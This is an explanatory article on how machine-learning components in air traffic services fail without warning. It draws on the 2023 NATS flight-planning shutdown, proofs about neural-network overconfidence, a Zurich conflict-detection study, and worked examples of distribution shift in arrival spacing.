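# How machine learning in air traffic services fails: silent errors, unfamiliar inputs and false sensor data

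## Where machine learning is used in air traffic services

Air traffic services are the ground services that keep aircraft apart, manage traffic flow and inform pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs them in the United States. NATS is the main provider in the United Kingdom, and most countries in continental Europe have their own, while EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental body, manages traffic flow across these European countries. Most control-room software follows explicit rules that engineers wrote, such as how to compute a distance and when to sound an alarm. Providers have begun to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from data instead. Some forecast congestion, some estimate how an aircraft will slow down before landing, and others turn radio speech into text.

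When a learned component stops working or triggers an alarm, the failure is obvious. A silent failure, in which a wrong or missing output looks normal on the screen, is harder to deal with. The harm it does depends a good deal on who is looking at the screen and how long they have before the aircraft get close.

### One flight and the people who decide

Hours before a flight from Hamburg to London Heathrow, the airline files a flight plan with the route, cruising level and departure time. The plan goes to EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which receives, initially processes and distributes flight plans for the European region, according to EUROCONTROL's *Optimised operational performance*. Flow managers there and in the control centres count how many flights will enter each sector, a block of airspace that one small team controls. If the count exceeds what the team can handle, they delay departures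 or reroute flights, but they do not talk to the pilots. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026) reports 35,133 flights a day and 3,086,222 minutes of flow delay for June 2026, or close to three minutes per flight.

When a flight leaves Hamburg for Heathrow, a tower controller clears the take-off and departure controllers guide the climb. Above 24,500 feet the flight belongs to the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which EUROCONTROL runs for north-western Germany and the Low Countries. Over the North Sea it passes to NATS's London Area Control Centre. En-route controllers at both centres look perhaps twenty minutes ahead at most, and change headings, levels and speeds to keep aircraft apart. Terminal controllers line up the arrivals for Heathrow. Heathrow's tower controller decides which aircraft may use the runway, and may have less than a minute between one aircraft leaving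 it and the next arriving.

All these controllers work to separation minima, the smallest distances or times allowed between two aircraft. In en-route airspace under radar, the minimum is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. Near airports the horizontal figure is often 3 miles. Behind a large aircraft, the limit may instead come from wake turbulence, the spinning air its wings leave behind. The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services* reports 49 combinations of aircraft for departures in Singapore, with gaps from 60 to 180 seconds. An Airbus A320 waits 100 seconds behind a Boeing 777, and a Boeing 737-300 waits 160 seconds behind an Airbus A380.

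The American system splits the work along the same line. Traffic managers plan flows and controllers keep aircraft apart, a distinction that Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds the FAA's new flow software, insists on in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

### From antenna to instruction

Controllers track aircraft using data from sensors such as secondary radar and ADS-B. Secondary radar sends a signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with its identity and altitude. The antenna's direction and the reply's delay give the aircraft's position. With ADS-B, the aircraft broadcasts its identity and its own estimate of its position without waiting for a radar signal. That estimate usually comes from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. Because no ground station has measured the position, ADS-B is vulnerable to spoofing, the sending of false signals that a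 receiver accepts as real.

Multilateration measures an aircraft's position by comparing when several receivers pick up the same transmission from it. The difference in arrival time between two receivers gives the difference in their distances from the aircraft: d₁ − d₂ = c(t₁ − t₂), where c is the speed of light. A time difference of one microsecond corresponds to about 300 metres. On a flat map, each pair of receivers places the aircraft on a curve, and the curves from different pairs cross at its position.

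Tracking software then matches the reports that belong to one aircraft and merges them into a track, a running estimate of position, speed and heading. Flight-data software links the track to a flight plan, so the controller sees a symbol labelled with the aircraft's callsign and destination. A trajectory predictor estimates the aircraft's future path from the track.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs to one such predictor. The predictor is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a digital twin of UK en-route airspace, a simulation that runs on real traffic data. Radar positions arrive every 6 seconds. The predictor starts from the latest position and adds the filed flight plan and the instructions controllers have already given. The twin also uses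 wind fields from a European weather centre. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles between radar updates, so even a perfect display is slightly out of date.

The controller looks at the traffic display, decides on an instruction, and gives it to the pilot by radio or as a text message over data link. The pilot repeats a spoken instruction back. In many centres the controller also enters the instruction into the system, which uses it to predict the aircraft's path. If the controller doesn't enter a new level, the software keeps predicting a climb to the old one.

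A learned component usually sits in the middle of this chain. It often receives tracks and plans that other software has already merged, which carry little information about which sensor a position came from. A wrong track that looks plausible can go unnoticed because it does not stop flights, whereas a break in the chain is obvious. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that a telecommunications outage at US en-route centres on 13 November 2026 stopped flights across the country for about four hours.

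### How a model learns from past traffic

Most predictors in this field are trained by supervised learning. One example is predicting how many seconds each arriving aircraft will spend on the runway, which *Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories* studies for Zurich. Each past landing supplies an input x, such as the approach track, aircraft type and wind, and a known answer y, the number of seconds that aircraft spent on the runway. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function f until its average error over the n landings in the training data, (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), is as small as the developers can make it, where L measures how far a prediction is from the answer.

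Developers keep back two more sets of landings. They use the validation data to choose between versions of the model. They use the test data, which they should touch only once and at the end, to estimate the error to expect in service. The estimate holds only if new landings come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning the same mix of aircraft, winds and procedures in about the same proportions. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust* (2021), Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos reviewed research on air traffic and found that many papers used a limited set of routes, aircraft types or weather conditions. Those papers' results therefore hold only for traffic that resembles the training data.

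In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a score instead of known answers. It tries actions in a simulator and shifts toward those that score higher. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. Project Bluebird uses them to write practice scenarios.

### What is in service and what is still research

Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues also saw that far more models had been published than were in use in control rooms. Five years later, that gap has narrowed most in flow prediction. Before flight plans arrive, Europe's flow managers forecast routes with a tool called PREDICT, which assumes that a flight will follow the route recently taken by the same or similar flights. *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction* proposes learning airlines' route choices from historical data instead. Santurbano's *Keynote Presentation* lists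 machine learning at Maastricht for predicting route deviations around military activity, take-off times and which flights will skip a sector.

The widest deployment is probably in the United States, where the FAA's SMART tool recommends routes and departure times to traffic managers. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the tool covered all 22 en-route centres by November 2026. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford complains that none of the agency's facilities has a single picture of the whole national airspace.

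Machine learning is also used in spacing aircraft on final approach, though it takes some care to separate the learned parts from the rest. EUROCONTROL's *RWY Throughput Enhancement Solutions* describes an indicator that shows controllers the target distance between one arriving aircraft and the next. The aircraft behind must keep the largest of the gaps required by the wake minimum, the radar minimum and the time the runway needs to clear. Setting the target is complicated by compression, the shrinking of the gap when the leader slows down first. Suppose two aircraft fly 5 miles apart at 160 knots, and the leader slows to 130 knots four miles from the runway. By the time it crosses the runway threshold, the gap has shrunk by 0.9 miles. A model that predicted a speed of 140 knots for the leader would have allowed for a loss of only 0.6 miles, and the pair would end up a third of a mile closer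 than planned.

In *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream*, SESAR JU, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, presents a tool that manages this compression. A newer version, described in SESAR JU's *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, learns the speed profiles from data. EUROCONTROL offers such models as a service called COAST. Each airport gets a model built from its own weather and flight history, according to EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network*. Another product, Intelligent Approach, is already used at Heathrow and Toronto and by the Dutch provider LVNL. SESAR JU says it calculates spacing from current conditions. A program can do this with fixed formulas, so the product's success does not show whether learned models work. Singapore's civil aviation authority was still testing a countdown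 for departures in February 2026.

Software has long detected conflicts between aircraft, but machine-learning software that resolves them is still experimental. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says that the current aids for Maastricht's controllers only detect conflicts, and that the planned successor would propose solutions and, in conditions such as night traffic, carry some out itself. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a three-day simulation with eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. They separated traffic with conflict detection alone, then with added advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and then with advice from a method that experts had designed. SESAR JU considered it too early to give results.

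Project Bluebird has built agents that issue instructions themselves. The agents took the radar exams that NATS sets for its trainee controllers, and failed. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon blames processing power rather than the agents' logic. To keep one agent responsive in real time, the team had to limit how far ahead it planned, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. He may well be right, but an agent that cannot plan in time is no use in a control room, whatever the reason. Aerospace America reports that the partners' next step was an experiment, planned for 2026, in which an agent would receive live traffic data. NATS (2026) announced that it had used the digital twin in autumn 2025 to assess applicants for controller training.

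Speech recognition is also used at Maastricht in the training simulator, where a misheard word does not affect real aircraft. It reduces the need for staff to play pilots, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training*, and captures how trainees communicate, according to the same publisher's *Eurocontrol MUAC demonstrates training developments at Airspace World 2026* (2026).

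Remote towers replace the view from the tower window with cameras and screens, and NATS has controlled London City Airport that way since 2021. Remote towers don't necessarily use image recognition. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists detecting debris and wildlife on runways as a use case for computer vision, but this is weak evidence that any such system is in service.

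The times in the table are rough estimates based on aircraft speeds and how far ahead each user plans.

| Function | Output | User | Time left to correct an error | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow prediction | Expected flights per sector; suggested routes and departure times | Flow or traffic manager | Hours; less for flights already in the air | Deployed: 22 US centres, according to Ryan |
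| Trajectory prediction | Future positions, in some models with a range of uncertainty | En-route controller; conflict-detection software | Minutes | Research for the probabilistic model of Keane and colleagues; Santurbano lists learned traffic forecasts at Maastricht |
| Arrival spacing | Distance or time to keep behind the aircraft ahead | Approach and tower controllers | One to five minutes | Learned models on offer to airports from EUROCONTROL; departure version on trial in Singapore |
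| Conflict detection and resolution | Warning of a future loss of separation; suggested heading or level | En-route controller | Two to twenty minutes | Conventional detection deployed; learned resolution in research and simulation, as CANSO and Unmanned Airspace show |
| Speech recognition | Text of instructions and of pilots' replies | Instructor, controller or other software | Seconds on a live frequency | Deployed in training at Maastricht, according to ATC Network |
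| Remote-tower cameras | Marked aircraft, vehicles, debris or animals | Tower controller | Seconds | Remote towers deployed; learned detection a use case in Waller |

### The same error in a plan and in a separation

If an aircraft's predicted time over a point is two minutes too late, the error matters little to a flow manager. One sector's traffic count may be off by one, and one departure may be held unnecessarily. New data will correct the forecast several times before the flight arrives, and a controller will separate the aircraft that do arrive. The consequences are the kind that FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* attributes to poor planning: delay, extra fuel, missed connections and lost capacity.

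An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, more than three times the 5-mile en-route separation minimum. If the software's timing is wrong by two minutes, two crossing aircraft that it predicts will pass 16 miles apart could reach the same point together. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close 16 miles every minute, so from 50 miles apart they are within the minimum in under three minutes. In that time the controller has to notice the problem on a display that shows nothing wrong, work out a solution, find a gap on a busy frequency and wait for an aircraft to turn. After that, the only protection left is the safety nets, which are independent alerts that warn of an imminent collision.

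Flow errors can still do harm. Bad separation advice affects two aircraft or a handful, while one bad forecast can move hundreds of flights. If it sends them into a sector that looked half empty, the controllers there lose the spare minutes they would have used to catch other mistakes. Flow errors are also harder to trace. A controller can see a mispredicted aircraft leave its expected path within a few radar updates. A flow manager who finds a sector overloaded in the afternoon can blame the weather, late departures or an airline's change of plan, and may never check the morning's forecast.

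## How a learned component fails without warning

Satellite navigation engineers have long had to deal with wrong answers that look right, and they treat this as a problem of integrity. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines integrity as the trust a user can place in the correctness of a navigation system's information, including the system's ability to warn users in time when they should not rely on it. Accuracy is a separate measure, which civil aviation tends to state at the 95th percentile, so one position in twenty can be worse than the stated error. Integrity requirements concern the rare large errors that can kill people, and they range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%.

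To make this measurable, engineers set an alert limit, the largest error an application can tolerate, and a time to alert, the longest acceptable delay before a warning. A receiver in flight cannot measure its own error because it does not know its true position, so it computes a protection level, a radius that should contain the true position except with a tiny, agreed probability. When that radius exceeds the alert limit, the user gets a warning.

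If the alert limit is 2 miles and the protection level is 3 miles, a warning appears even when the position is nearly perfect, and controllers lose some capacity because they have to space that aircraft more widely. If the protection level is half a mile and the real error is 3 miles, no warning appears. Navipedia calls this hazardously misleading information. A learned component that outputs a single number has no equivalent of a protection level, so it cannot trigger a warning even when its error is large.

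### The shutdown of 28 August 2023

A UK flight planning system failed very visibly on a busy public holiday in 2023. An independent panel reconstructed the failure for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software followed written rules rather than patterns learned from data.

At 08:32 NATS received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The airline had filed it correctly, and EUROCONTROL had routinely added extra waypoints, the named points that define a route. NATS's software then had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace. It found the entry point and looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates did not, because EUROCONTROL had added them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original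 plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry.

The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that corrupt data could not reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself, so both were down within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It was meant to cover a hardware fault and gave no protection against a logic error in the software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections that people assumed were independent.

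Each time engineers reconnected the system, the message queue resent the same plan and the system stopped again. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 and the last flow restrictions ended at 18:03. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result.

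The panel thought the software should have set the bad plan aside and carried on with the others. NATS replied that the software could not detect whether one plan was corrupt or many, and that stopping would at least trigger an alarm. Later tests weakened this defence by showing that the original 2018 software had a check that would have sent the plan to a person and kept running. The supplier's 2021 rewrite left the check out. NATS had not known the check existed, so its loss went unnoticed for two years until the failure. Stopping is still the right choice if the only alternative is passing nonsense to controllers.

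A failure that sets off an alarm also may not alert everyone it affects. NATS's engineers began their checks within minutes, but Regional and City Airports, an airport operator, learned of the problem from BBC News more than two hours later.

The CAA panel could build a minute-by-minute timeline because it had an alarm to start from. A silent failure gives investigators no such starting point, and if the aircraft happen to stay apart, probably nobody will investigate. The argument about learned components in air traffic services therefore relies heavily on proofs, experiments with images and text, and laboratory prototypes. One useful prototype is the conflict detector in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* by Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), who place it at technology readiness level 1, the lowest of the usual nine.

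### High confidence far from the data

Many classifiers compute a score s and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 3 gives 95.3%, and a score of 9 gives 99.99%. Suppose the score is proportional to one input and reaches 3 at the edge of the training data. An input three times as large then scores 9. The developers have no data near that input, yet the calculated chance of error falls from about 1 in 21 to about 1 in 8,000.

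Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves this way. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its scores follow a straight-line formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the input and V and a are constant.

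As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. In that region, the score of class k is α(Vₖ·x) + aₖ, so the gap between the top class and every other class grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two classes, then pushes the top class's probability towards 100%. The proof holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region has two classes with identical rows in V. A normally trained network is very unlikely to violate this condition.

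Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce a model's overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not catch these errors, because the model's confidence in them is high.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out, and so is the altitude of a real airliner. But an altitude field in a database can contain values that no airliner could reach. If a model trained on metres receives feet, every altitude is 3.3 times too large, which is slightly further out than the example above.

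Later work reduced this overconfidence and suggested that it was less universal than it had seemed. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) treats the network's weights as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers. It shows that doing this even for the last layer alone, which takes little computation, stops confidence from climbing to 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that such networks can still understate their uncertainty far from the data, because the variance of the output grows only with the square of the distance. The proposed extension makes it grow with the cube.

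*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) takes a simpler approach, adding an extra class that gets the highest probability far from the training data. Replacing confidence with another measure of uncertainty is less promising, because *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, for ReLU networks and under certain assumptions, the other common measures also settle at fixed values as an input moves away from the training data. The theorem does not cover the smoother units that many current networks use. In measurements reported in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), however, the output of a network built from one of these units, GELU, still grew without limit in both directions.

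In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight sets of images and text, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best single answer a model could give without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants largely determined the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network. These findings don't contradict the theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but they do mean that a sharp rise in confidence is not the normal response to every unfamiliar input.

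Kang and colleagues describe the constant as a cautious answer, and for sorting photographs it often is. For conflict detection I would call it the opposite of cautious, because the constant is the share of each class in the training data. Only 5% of the samples in the data of Pérez-Castán and colleagues were close encounters, so a model trained on that data that fell back on the constant would give a close encounter a probability of only 5%.

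 A network that fell back on that constant would give every strange input a 5% chance of conflict, and the screen would show nothing.

Developers can change a network's default response to unfamiliar inputs by changing the scoring. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so networks tended to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. The same scoring would not make abstaining the best default for a conflict detector if 95% of cases are harmless, because always answering "no conflict" would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on average. Abstaining would be better only if the penalty for a missed conflict exceeded 19 points.

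### A distance with no error range

The detector built by Pérez-Castán and colleagues uses decision trees instead of a neural network, and it fails in more ordinary ways. They took ADS-B tracks from high-level airspace near Zurich over 15 days in June 2019 and shifted flights in time to create more close encounters. This gave them 60,469 pairs of aircraft and about 2.8 million samples, each describing one pair at one moment. One model predicts how close the two aircraft will come. Another predicts whether the pair is a "situation of interest", meaning that the aircraft will pass within 10 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

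The distance model's typical error, measured as the root mean square, is 3.3 miles. Suppose it predicts that two aircraft at the same level will pass 8 miles apart. If the errors followed a bell curve of that width, the real distance would be under the 5-mile minimum about 18% of the time. With a typical error of 0.3 miles, the risk would be negligible, but the controller's screen would show 8 miles in both cases.

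The error also changes during an encounter. Predictions got worse as the aircraft approached each other. The researchers had expected them to improve, since less remains uncertain, and could not fully explain the result. For one pair, successive predictions differed by up to 8 miles.

Some of the predicted distances were negative. NATS's flight-planning software stopped when it was given an impossible route, but this model output impossible distances in the same way as any others. A one-line check would catch a negative distance, but not a prediction of 12 miles when the true distance is 4 miles, because 12 miles is plausible.

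### A missed conflict looks like an empty sky

When the system misses a conflict, the display looks the same as it would if there were none, so nothing prompts the controller to check. A false alert is annoying, but the controller can look at the two aircraft and see that they are not in conflict.

To cut false alerts, Pérez-Castán and colleagues propose alerting the controller only when the classifier flags a pair of aircraft and the other model's predicted distance between them is under 10 miles. Under this rule, 99.9% of alerts are correct. But the rule misses 16% of real situations of interest, and 4.5% of those misses are actual conflicts. Out of 1,000 real situations of interest, 160 produce no alert, and about 7 of those are conflicts. The researchers conclude that the rule reduces missed and false alerts to 0.1%, which does not follow from their own figures.

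The count seems to cover individual moments rather than whole encounters, so a pair that the rule misses at one moment may trigger an alert some seconds later, and the rule may then miss it again. The classifier's answer changed at least once during the encounter for 20.6% of the pairs.

### Missing inputs, slow drift and invented text

Models need a value in every field, and real data has gaps. Pérez-Castán and colleagues filled missing ADS-B values with the average of the reports before and after. That is reasonable for recorded data, but in live use the report after the gap has not arrived. A live system would have to reuse the last value or guess. If it reuses a position for 30 seconds, an aircraft at 480 knots is 4 nautical miles from where the model places it. Averaging can also produce errors, since the simple average of the headings 350° and 010° is 180°, the opposite direction. In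 each case the model receives a valid number and cannot distinguish it from a measured one unless the developers add a field that marks it as filled in.

The 2023 shutdown also involved a less visible version of this problem. NATS's system holds processed flight data for the next four hours and keeps showing it to controllers after processing stops. The CAA panel explains that this data then gradually becomes outdated as aircraft change speed, route or level. Staff therefore used their capacity for manual entry mainly on flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, however many hours of data the system stored.

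Inputs can also be present and up to date but wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit. A temperature of 15°C is 59°F, and both numbers are believable temperatures, so a simple range check may accept either.

Some models are accurate when they enter service but get worse later, because traffic comes to differ from the data they were trained on. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications on monitoring models in operation, describes this decline as gradual. It also notes that the correct answers are often unavailable at runtime, so operators must watch for indirect signs such as a change in the inputs.

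How easily a provider can detect silent errors depends on the task. An arrival-spacing model predicts a landing speed, and radar shows the actual speed a few minutes later, so a provider that records both can see the error grow. Conflict detection is much harder to check. If a controller turns an aircraft after an alert, nobody finds out whether it would otherwise have come too close to the other aircraft.

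Language models have their own way of failing, because they produce likely continuations of a text, which may be false. A model asked for a waypoint on a route it has little data about can produce five pronounceable letters that look like a waypoint name but match no real location. An instructor can correct this in one of Project Bluebird's practice scenarios, but an invented time in a summary of runway closures would look as plausible as the real ones, and a reader would have to check the original notice to find the error. These examples are inferred from how the models work and do not describe reported control-room incidents.

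### Accuracy when conflicts are rare

Developers can miss all of this if they judge a detector by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Suppose 10,000 pairs of aircraft include 10 conflicts. A detector that never alerts is right about the other 9,990, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A second detector finds 9 of the 10 conflicts but gives 50 false alerts. It makes 51 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.49%.

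| Measure | Never alerts | Finds 9, with 50 false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.49% |
| Recall: share of real conflicts found | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: share of alerts that are real | No alerts to judge | 15% |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy, but its recall is zero because it never raises an alert. The second detector has poor precision, and controllers may start to ignore its alerts because five in six are false, but it is still more useful because some of its alerts are real.

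Pérez-Castán and colleagues report 0.99 for accuracy, recall and precision. With 5% of samples in the rare class, a detector that never alerted would have an accuracy of 0.95. If their recall figure refers to the situations of interest, the classifier alone misses about 1% of them, and the combined rule misses 16% mostly because it also requires the distance model to agree.

Calibration measures whether the stated probabilities match how often conflicts occur. Of 200 pairs to which a well-calibrated detector gives a 95% chance of conflict, about 190 should turn out to be conflicts. If only 120 do, the detector is overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, because a detector that gave every one of the 10,000 pairs a 0.1% chance of conflict would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any conflicts. Good calibration on familiar traffic also doesn't guarantee good calibration on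 unfamiliar traffic, because the rise in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs far from the data used to check calibration.

An overall average can also hide a high error rate in one subgroup, so developers need to measure errors for each subgroup. Suppose that 8 of the 10 conflicts involve aircraft in level flight and 2 involve a climbing aircraft, and that the detector misses one of the climbs. Recall is then 90% overall but 50% for climbs. These samples are too small for reliable estimates. Even the overall result, 9 out of 10, is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A provider would need far more conflicts to learn how well the detector handles climbs, and real conflicts are scarce.

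Pérez-Castán and colleagues found the worsening predictions near Zurich by breaking down the error in this way. They plotted it against the time left before the aircraft were closest, which showed a pattern that the single figure of 3.3 miles did not. The EASA development method they were following did not require this step.

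## Traffic and weather unlike the training data

Pérez-Castán and colleagues trained and tested their conflict detector on the same 15 days of June 2019, in one sector near Zurich. A provider cannot infer from its accuracy of 0.99 on those days how well it would work in January, in the next sector or during thunderstorms.

### Four kinds of difference

A model predicts an outcome y from inputs x. Its training data come from a distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). This distribution can change in how often each input occurs, p(x), or in how likely each outcome is for a given input, p(y | x).

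The mix of traffic can change while each kind of traffic behaves as before, and this alone can lower a detector's precision. In the Zurich data, the share of situations of interest was artificially set at 5%. *Machine Learning classification techniques applied to static air traffic conflict detection* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez-Sanz and colleagues, 2022) reports a recall of 65% and a precision of 59% for an earlier, simpler version of the detector. Among 10,000 pairs with 500 situations of interest, that means about 325 correct alerts and 230 false ones. If real traffic had only 50 situations of interest in 10,000 pairs, and the detector were exactly as good as before on each kind of pair, it would raise about 33 correct alerts and 240 false ones, so its precision would drop to 12%.

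The relation between input and outcome can change too. Suppose an airport used to ask pilots to hold 160 knots until five miles from the runway and now asks them to hold it until four. The aircraft types, winds and runways in the data look the same, but the aircraft slow down later than the model predicts. A check on the inputs would not detect the change, although the recorded landing speeds would show the error. *The Silent Problem* (2022), which is about healthcare models, calls a change in the inputs data drift and a change in this relation concept drift. It describes the pandemic as causing both.

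Some inputs are entirely new, such as an aircraft type's first landing at an airport or a flight that continues after its radio fails. The model still returns a number, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether that number is reliable.

Thin coverage in the training data can make a model unreliable even when traffic and weather have not changed. Suppose a provider approves a model for headwinds up to 40 knots, and the training data contain 30,000 landings in less than 20 knots of wind and eleven in more than 35. A landing in 38 knots is within the approved conditions, but the model has very little data on which to base its prediction. This weakness can exist from the first day of service without being visible in the average test error.

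### The stated domain and the recorded traffic

A component's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. People write this domain down, whereas the training distribution depends on what the data contained. An input can therefore fall within one but not the other.

The digital twin of UK airspace built by Project Bluebird shows how this happens. According to Keane and colleagues, its domain is civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and the team wants to keep emergency, military and police flights out of the data. The flights in the table are invented to fit that domain.

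| | Plenty of similar traffic in the data | Little or no similar traffic in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | A Boeing 737 cruising at 36,000 feet | A business jet at 51,000 feet |
| Outside the domain | A military transport cruising like an airliner | A fighter in a steep climb |

The prediction for the military transport may be good until the aircraft does something airliners don't do. The business jet is more of a problem because its prediction is valid according to the documents.

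Pérez-Castán and colleagues propose disregarding any sample whose values lie outside the limits of their data. Altitudes in that data range from 36,025 to 44,950 feet, ground speeds from 343 to 555 knots, and vertical rates from a descent of 2,928 feet per minute to a climb of 2,136 feet per minute. An aircraft at 44,000 feet, flying at 350 knots and descending at 2,900 feet per minute, is within all three limits. But at least half of the samples have a vertical rate of exactly zero, and the data may contain nothing close to this aircraft's combination of values.

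Checking combinations of values is much harder. Keane and colleagues mention a suggestion in EASA's draft guidance to divide the space of inputs into boxes and confirm that the data fill them. The Zurich detector starts from six basic variables for each of two aircraft. Dividing each of these 12 variables into ten bands gives 10¹² boxes, and 2.8 million samples can fill at most 0.0003% of them. Most of the empty boxes don't need filling because they describe impossible or irrelevant traffic, but someone still has to identify the ones that do.

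The number of samples also overstates how varied the data are. The earlier version drew on 7,116 flights in the same sector and period. If the later one used the same flights, each appears on average in about 17 of the 60,469 pairs. The researchers split the samples at random between training and validation data, although successive samples from one encounter are nearly identical, so a model can do well in validation by memorizing encounters. A test on a different month would be far more informative.

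The choice of sector can also affect which inputs a model has. The earlier version left out vertical rate because it hardly affected predictions among cruising aircraft. In a sector full of aircraft climbing away from an airport, a controller would look at vertical rate almost immediately, but that model would have no input for it.

Data cleaning further reduces the training data's coverage. Keane and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that share a callsign by mistake, which produces apparently impossible speeds. A filter may discard both flights when it should separate their tracks. Such filters probably remove unusual flights more often than ordinary ones.

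### Half a mile short on final approach

A modest error does damage most directly in arrival spacing, because the prediction is meant to remove spare distance. In *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues describe the two distances that EUROCONTROL's tool marks for the controller. One is the distance a pair of aircraft must have between them at the end, and the other is the larger distance to set up beforehand, which allows for compression.

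As an illustration, suppose two arriving aircraft must be 3 nautical miles apart when the leader crosses the runway threshold. The model predicts that the gap will close by 0.8 miles, so the controller spaces them 3.8 miles apart. If the gap closes by 1.3 miles instead, they will be only 2.5 miles apart.

A speed error of only 12 knots is enough to do this. If the follower holds v₁ while the leader flies the last d miles at v₂, the gap shrinks by d(v₁/v₂ − 1). With d at 4 miles and the follower at 160 knots, the gap shrinks by 0.8 miles if the leader flies at 133 knots, as the model predicted, and by 1.3 miles if it flies at 121. A cruder tool that allowed 1.5 miles for every pair would have put these two 4.5 miles apart, leaving 3.2 miles after the gap shrank. But it would also leave 0.7 miles of unneeded space between every pair that closes by the usual 0.8 miles, which is why airports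 want the prediction.

The pandemic could have produced this error. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the speed an aircraft needs on approach varies with the square root of its weight. A nearly empty airliner can be 17% lighter than usual, and would then need about 9% less speed, or 121 knots instead of 133. De Petris and colleagues list aircraft type, airline, runway, wake category and wind among the features on which they check their models. An empty A320 from a familiar airline, on a familiar runway in a familiar wind, would pass all of those checks.

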